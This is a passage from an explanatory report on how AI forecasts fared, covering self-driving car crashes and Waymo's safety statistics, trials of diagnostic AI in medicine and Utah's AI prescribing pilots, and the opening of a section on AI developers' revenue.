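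But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The forecasts were therefore much less accurate about the number of cars than about when the first ones would arrive. Some people also predicted the technology's progress well. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) mentions a 2010 article predicting that the technology would take at least eight more years, and Inverse suggested in 2019 that it might first be used in small, fenced-off areas.

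### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, it was about 370 feet away from her, several times the distance a car needs to brake to a stop on a dry road.

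The software tracked Herzberg the whole time but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her, and Fortune (2019) quotes the finding that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". By the time it detected that a crash was imminent, normal braking was no longer enough. Uber had set up the system so that it couldn't make an emergency stop, and relied on the operator to do so. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

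The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine seems to be working well. According to GearBrain, Uber suspended its trials in the United States and Canada, and Arizona's governor then barred it from testing in the state.

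People cross roads away from crossings every day, so this was a basic gap in the design. The crash is strong evidence that Uber was careless, but weaker evidence about the limits of the technology. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The crash that ended GM's robotaxi business began on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped with her underneath. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car didn't detect her there, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

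Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision. But a human driver would almost certainly have known that there was a person under the car, even if they had never been in such a situation. Another driver had started the accident, but the software's normal response made it considerably worse.

Cruise then misled the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of the crash, but technical trouble cut off the part showing the dragging, and the staff didn't mention the dragging themselves. They sent the full video that day, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November.

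Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. California took away its permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reports. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

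Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Its cars were still running in January 2024, though some observers had taken Cruise's troubles as evidence against the whole field. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* wrote that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated" now that the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets.

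### Rare situations and the miles needed to prove safety

A car can drive perfectly in a demonstration and still be years from carrying the public. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a person trapped under the car, and each occurs on average once every million miles. A car would then encounter one about every 1,000 miles, so a ten-mile demonstration would have a 99% chance of including none. After 1.3 million miles, the distance Google's fleet had driven by itself by 2015, engineers would not have seen about 270 of the 1,000 kinds. A fleet driving four million miles a week would encounter about 4,000 odd situations in that time.

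Proving that cars are safe also takes a lot of driving, because human drivers rarely kill anyone on a given mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how much. Let R be the chance of getting through one mile without a death. The chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ, so a fleet that manages this has shown, with confidence C, that it is at least as safe as R when

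C = 1 − Rⁿ

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which makes R = 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the fleet's actual death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

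Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove by test driving that their cars were safe enough before selling them. But injuries are much more common than deaths. At the reported rate of 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was no higher.

### Waymo's crash record

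Waymo (2023) reported the company's first million miles without a human driver. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. Waymo compares its crashes on those miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The last two columns below are calculated from its published totals.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
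|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

Waymo therefore had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in each of the other two groups. Luck can't explain the gap, even though Waymo had only three serious crashes. By the usual statistics for rare events, a fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance would have only about a 2% chance of having three or fewer. Nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

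The size of the improvement depends a lot on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and it had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, and a self-driving car can do little to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

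The record is far less informative about deaths. Waymo passed 275 million miles in early July, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. At four million miles a week, Waymo would take about 42 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate its death rate precisely.

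Waymo has also used simulation to estimate its effect on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, though a simulation of past crashes can't include new kinds that the software might cause.

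### Who the human drivers are

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies report a larger share of their crashes than ordinary drivers do. Ordinary drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, while companies had to report even minor contact to NHTSA until a rule change in 2025. Waymo takes human crashes from police records and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the missing third. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, so its advantage in those categories is probably somewhat larger than it looks.

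The human crash figures come from passenger vehicles in the same counties and exclude motorways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It can't adjust for the time of day, and snow is so rare in these cities that the results don't measure how safe the cars are in it.

The human group also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Including them makes sense for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on its streets. A sober, attentive driver who wants to know whether Waymo drives better than they do would need a comparison with similar drivers, but nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive.

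Empty seats probably don't explain much of the 82% drop in Waymo's injury crashes, though critics could also raise that objection. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. But the counts include injuries to anyone in the crash, and airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether there are passengers, also fell by 82%.

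### Checks by insurers

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It handles unreported crashes in the opposite way from Waymo, leaving the human figures unchanged and removing the robotaxi crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported to the police.

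By this method, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own 82%, which is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't depend on its correction for unreported crashes. The results for all crashes varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

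The researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to report, and they counted only 22% of the 736 they examined from several companies. They excluded crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, for instance. A stricter reading would reduce Waymo's advantage. The study also relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. Other companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them.

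Insurance claims provide a check on safety that partly accounts for fault. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the better safety equipment in modern cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's part in the study makes it less independent than the IIHS study.

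The improvement has also lasted as the service has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek, it found an 85% reduction in serious injuries, compared with 95% now that Waymo has driven almost five times as far.

### Recalls and remote help

Crash rates miss some kinds of bad driving. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. That October NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. These incidents hurt nobody, so they don't appear among the injury crashes, but a fleet that keeps passing stopped school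 buses could eventually kill a child.

If a fleet's software gets the rule about school buses wrong, thousands of cars are dangerous at once, whereas a person who doesn't know the rule makes only one car dangerous. However, a single update can fix the whole fleet.

When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can request more information about its surroundings from a remote worker. The crash figures therefore measure the cars and these workers together. Waymo says remote help has contributed to its safe expansion, and that an outside audit found its arrangements in line with good practice.

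The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic, thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether self-driving cars succeed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), he names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the only American companies that matter, leaving out Tesla. He is right that the intervention rate affects the cost of the service and helps show how capable the software is on its own. It matters less to a passenger or pedestrian, who is equally safe whether the software or a remote worker solved the problem.

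### How far the service has spread

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in late October. That is about five times its entire driverless area at the end of 2019.

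The service is still far smaller than the one Waymo and Jaguar described in 2018. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each city, which add up to a little over 3,600 cars, compared with the 20,000 Jaguar was going to build. Hubbard's figures from the California regulator show about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be nearly 90,000 a day. The four million rides a month in Herger's title, which he poses as a question, would be about 130,000 a day. By either figure, Waymo provides roughly a tenth of the million daily trips described in 2018.

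Growth has also slowed. From May 2023 to April 2025, Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months. eWeek calculated that at this rate they would probably pass a million by early 2026. The two estimates above imply between 600,000 and 930,000 weekly rides in September. Mileage shows a similar slowdown. EVwire reports a total of more than 220 million miles by March 2026, so the total grew by about 23% over the next three months, a rate that would double it in around ten months. Forecasters who extended the two-year trend therefore overestimated growth in the third year, although the service kept growing quickly.

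In China, the internet company Baidu said its Apollo Go service was providing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, as many as Waymo had provided that April. So driverless taxis don't depend on one company or one country's regulators. But ride counts measure deployment, not safety. Comparing Apollo Go's safety with Waymo's would require mileage, crash reports and a local comparison group.

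### What the delay implies for other kinds of AI

Sceptics can reasonably infer from self-driving cars that an AI may do well in tests but still need years of work before it can do a whole job unsupervised. Driving is a narrow job that most adults can learn, and companies spent billions on automating it, yet driverless cars are still uncommon years after the promised dates. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Waymo's cars drive without supervision only in certain areas and conditions, and the company had to open its service city by city.

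How well the lesson of self-driving cars applies to other uses of AI depends partly on how reliable the AI needs to be. At the rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers finish about 99.998% of five-mile trips without being in an injury crash. A car with a 1% chance of an injury crash on each of these trips would be about 500 times as dangerous as a human driver. METR considers even 99% success too hard to measure on its software tasks. Most office work doesn't need nearly as much reliability as driving, so AI could become useful there much sooner.

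Programmers can also rerun a failed job and keep the attempt that passes the tests, whereas a collision can't be undone. Retrying helps software far more than cars, even though an agent often fails repeatedly on the same hard task.

Developers can also improve a system faster when its failures do little harm. A car on the road meets rare situations only as fast as traffic produces them, which is one reason Google's fleet needed six years to drive 1.3 million miles. A company that trains a programming agent can run thousands of tasks at once and let the agent fail at most of them. Self-driving companies use simulators for the same purpose, but they have to make the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, while a programming agent's test environment can run real programs.

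For these reasons, the delay in self-driving cars is weak evidence that progress in programming or mathematics will be slow. It is better evidence about AI that controls machinery, moves money or treats patients, and about some software work. An agent that writes code for a person to test can fail without doing much harm, but an agent with permission to change a company's live database may permanently destroy records. Testing also limits harm only if someone notices the failure, and GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI looked like a finding. As companies supervise agents less, more of the agents' mistakes will do harm before anyone can correct them, as a driverless car's mistakes can.

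## AI in medical diagnosis

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current AI boom, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though the data science podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage didn't object.

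Ten years after Hinton's prediction, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists, even though their number has grown by about 10% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). American radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, so students who avoided the field on Hinton's advice would otherwise have finished training by now and be easing the shortage.

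Many radiologists now use AI. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that flag abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. But Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false.

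Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he thinks that he was right about the general direction and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists handling a few tricky ones.

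### Why radiologists still have jobs

Hinton's advice was based on the assumption that radiologists mostly read images. They also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one task in a complex job, people spend more time on the others.

American payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that money, however accurate the AI was. It is also unclear who would be liable if the AI missed a tumour.

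Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because regulator-approved AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Rad AI, a company whose software writes the conclusions of radiology reports, says this saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. That is perhaps a tenth of a long shift, so the saving is much smaller than the growth in work.

Several of these obstacles are unrelated to how well AI reads scans, and a change in the law could remove some of them. The demand for radiologists is therefore good evidence that deployment can lag far behind capability, but it is weak evidence about how well AI can read scans.

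### Tests on stored cases

Diagnostic AI is easiest to test on old cases that doctors have already diagnosed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

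A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

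Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, and another chooses tests to tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3 model.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
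|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel mostly saved money, since o3 was almost as accurate without it. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result, because Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases for a final test, and many of them were published after the models' training data ended.

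The comparison was unfair to the doctors, though. Medical Economics points out that they had to work without textbooks, colleagues or AI. They were also generalists, and a hospital would normally send such puzzling patients to specialists. The journal had chosen the cases because they were difficult and instructive, although Microsoft didn't pick out the hardest of them. Since every patient had a condition worth publishing, the test can't show how often the AI would suspect a rare tumour in someone with a cold.

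A newer version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gave the doctors reference materials. They got 36% right, while MAI-DxO got 83%, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from better models rather than from the panel. The doctors were still generalists working alone. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the system also beat generalists on emergency admissions, but only in a controlled benchmark.

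According to M3 Global Research, a team from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the charts of 76 emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That is a difference of about nine patients. Hospital staff had written the charts, so the model had the benefit of their questions and observations.

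*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) shows how much such results depend on which doctors and which AI are compared. It tested nine AI agents and four emergency doctors on real cases of chest pain. The best agent missed 22.4% of dangerous conditions. Two of the doctors missed about 26%, which was better than five of the agents, while another missed half. The doctors ordered about three imaging studies per patient, three times as many as an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. But on the cases that one of the better doctors handled, that agent missed 43.5% of dangerous conditions and the doctor missed 26.1%.

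### Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

Tests on stored cases can't show whether a system will work in a hospital it wasn't built for. In a 2018 paper in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues reported that neural networks they had trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, a network can score well partly by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

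IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, according to internal IBM documents described by the medical news site STAT in 2018. In one test case, the patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system largely on invented patients, with only 106 cases for ovarian cancer and 635 for lung cancer. Its recommendations therefore reflected the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital.

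In a published study at a hospital group in India, IBM's Watson agreed with a panel of cancer specialists on treatment for 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But nobody had tested whether patients did better when their doctors used it. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

The clearest failure in routine use involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a medical records software company. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis.

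Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to tune it on their own patients' data.

Both systems were older and unlike modern language models. The Michigan study is still strong evidence that a developer's figures can be badly wrong for another hospital, and that a product can spread widely before outsiders check it.

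### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for diagnostic AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

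In early results from a trial of AI-supported mammography, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

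*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard.

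Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening caught about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may have been treated needlessly, and two years is too short to tell which is more common.

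The reduction in work is the more certain benefit. The MASAI trial showed that AI could take over much of the second reader's job without a large rise in missed cancers. That is part of what Hinton predicted. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI could have done the screening alone.

### How an accurate test produces mostly false alarms

MASAI's figures also show why a test can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, and in MASAI it was 98.5% with or without AI. The share of alarms that are real also depends on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested:

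share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 100,000 women have AI-supported screening and 8 in every 1,000 have cancer, roughly the rate that MASAI's results imply for the AI group.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back for more tests | 644 | 1,488 | 2,132 |
| Cleared | 156 | 97,712 | 97,868 |
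| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

Only 30% of the women called back have cancer. The test wrongly flags just 1.5% of healthy women, but there are 124 times as many healthy women as women with cancer. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of healthy women, false alarms would fall to 496 per 100,000 women screened, and 56% of the women called back would have cancer.

The problem is much worse with a rarer disease. If one person in 10,000 has it and a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, screening 100,000 people will produce about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. An overall accuracy figure can hide this. A program that cleared all 100,000 women in the table would be 99.2% accurate but find no cancers.

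False alarms are tolerable in breast screening because further tests can rule out cancer, though the wait is frightening and some women have unnecessary biopsies. False alarms do more harm when staff have to respond to each one quickly. A nurse who learns that seven out of eight sepsis alerts are false may start to ignore them all.

### Trials of language models in care

The trial that comes closest to showing what language models do for ordinary patients took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda Health runs the clinics and relies on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit and warn them about possible mistakes. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the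 diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians used an AI decision-support tool. In a later, stricter test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

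Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 (2.0%) without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the result because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. The largest clinic, for example, treated 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

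Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. That may be partly because the notes were fuller, since the tool responded to what the officers typed. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while the language model cost $0.04.

Even good advice often had little effect. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully only 20% of the time and ignored it 23% of the time. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified. There was also little room for improvement, because treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Epocrates that it is much harder to turn better decisions into measurable benefits for patients, particularly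 in everyday primary care.

Smaller trials have found the same difficulty in combining people with AI. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A second trial by Goh's group tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and follow-up, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points. How much AI helps doctors therefore seems to depend on the task.

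Members of the public gain less from AI. In an Oxford trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain imagined having certain symptoms and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. When researchers gave language models the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Those using the models often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

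Real patients have used chatbots successfully for the narrower purpose of preparing for a consultation. In China, Tao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without using a chatbot first. The chatbot interviewed patients and prepared a summary for the doctor. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients used it on their own, and both doctors and patients rated communication better. The main outcomes were about the consultation, so the trial doesn't show whether diagnoses improved.

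Language models are clearly more capable at diagnosis than these results suggest. The Oxford trial is the best example, because the models' success rate fell by almost two-thirds when ordinary people had to question them. As with the trials of programmers and office workers, testing the model alone can badly overestimate what people will achieve with it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

A few companies are now trying to remove the doctor from some decisions. A 2024 law lets Utah temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't handle controlled drugs, change a treatment or prescribe anything new.

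Doctronic's pilot in Utah has three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. After about three months it was still in that phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

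In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board wanted the pilot suspended, but the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, News From The States reports. In May state officials considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record.

Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. This was the company's own comparison, and it tested treatment planning rather than prescription renewal. Renewing a prescription mainly requires noticing when a patient's situation has changed, for example because of a new illness or another drug.

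In October Utah let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then reviews a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

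The number of reviews limits what Nolla's pilot can show. By the same reasoning as in the calculation for self-driving cars, 500 decisions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 0.6%:

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

That may be safe enough for acne cream, because a bad choice will usually cause irritation that goes away, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can stop someone's heart. Utah has sensibly started with decisions where mistakes do relatively little harm, but success there will provide little evidence about whether AI can safely diagnose chest pain without a doctor.

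### What has happened to the 2018 worry

In 2018 sceptics could reasonably doubt that any diagnostic AI would perform as well in routine care as it had in the laboratory. Since the MASAI trial, that doubt is no longer reasonable for one task, breast screening with at least one radiologist reading every image. Critics also used to complain that each program could recognise only a few diseases, a limit that language models have largely overcome, at least on written cases.

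But a good result in one place doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. MASAI took place in one country, and Penda's trial took place in one private network of urban clinics that has better quality control than many others. A hospital with different patients or equipment would need to check the software locally, as the Michigan team did with the sepsis model.

There is still no good evidence that language models make patients healthier, or that AI can safely diagnose serious illness without supervision. People were responsible for the final decisions about care in MASAI and at Penda, which strengthens the evidence that assisted care is safe but makes it nearly irrelevant to AI working alone. Human oversight may also protect patients less over time. Wu warns that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the AI's mistakes, and trainees who rely on AI from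 the start may never learn to do that.

Better trials could settle some of this, but medical trials can take even longer than workplace ones. MASAI enrolled its first patients in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Their trial enrolled about 9,700 in twelve weeks, and at that pace recruitment alone would take nearly two and a half years.

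## Revenue, profit and productivity

In 2018 sceptics also complained that few firms were making money from AI. That complaint mixes four questions: how much revenue AI developers earn, whether they make a profit, whether their customers gain, and whether any of this shows up in national statistics. The evidence on the first two improved a lot in 2026 because accounts of both leading developers came out. The evidence on customers and the economy is older and harder to interpret.

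### What AI developers earn

Reports about AI companies usually give annualised revenue, which Epoch AI defines as recent revenue extrapolated over a year. A company that took in $5 billion last month has annualised revenue of $60 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August it was $105 billion. Technology companies very rarely keep doubling their sales every year once those sales exceed $1 billion, and these two were growing much faster than that.

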